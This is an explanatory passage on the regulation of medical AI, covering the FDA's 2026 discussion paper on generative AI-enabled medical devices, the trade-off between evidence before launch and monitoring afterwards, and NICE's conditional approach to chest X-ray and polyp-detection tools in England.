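In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on tools built on generative AI, such as chatbots. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. The agency is considering an approach inspired by how doctors qualify, in which tools would be tested first on benchmarks and then in clinical settings. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists five kinds of clinical test, from least to most demanding: tests on past patients' data, silent trials, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies, which may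 be randomised.

The amount of evidence required would depend on the risk. Advice about a poison ivy rash would need less than advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain. Companies would have to test the finished product, "not the foundation model standing alone" (the paper, quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). That would be better than relying on exam scores, but it might not catch the problem in the Oxford experiment, because an actor who has learned a script may mention symptoms that a real patient would leave out.

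The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get their devices cleared, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring continues as the product changes. This is a good argument about accuracy, but ordinary monitoring has no comparison group, so it can't show whether an accurate tool helps anyone. A hospital that monitored its X-ray software would have seen reports arrive sooner, but might never have learned that patients were diagnosed no sooner. Accepting more uncertainty before launch makes sense only if companies also have to compare patients with and without the product.

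New rules are probably some way off. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the paper, offering varied advice. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the key guidance followed years later. One existing rule, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans for updates, which let a company get certain future changes authorised in advance.

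### NICE's position in England

NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments and technology, considers patient benefit and cost as well as safety. Woznitza and colleagues report that it found too little evidence to recommend any AI product for reading chest X-rays, and asked only for careful evaluation. It named LungIMPACT as the one study that might answer the important clinical questions. For polyp detection, NICE allows hospitals to use six products while the companies collect more evidence.

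Such conditional approval gets tools to patients sooner, but data from users alone can't show what would have happened without the tool. The NHS trusts due to get chest X-ray software by 2029 probably won't all start at once, so the health service could choose the order at random and run the rollout as a stepped-wedge trial.
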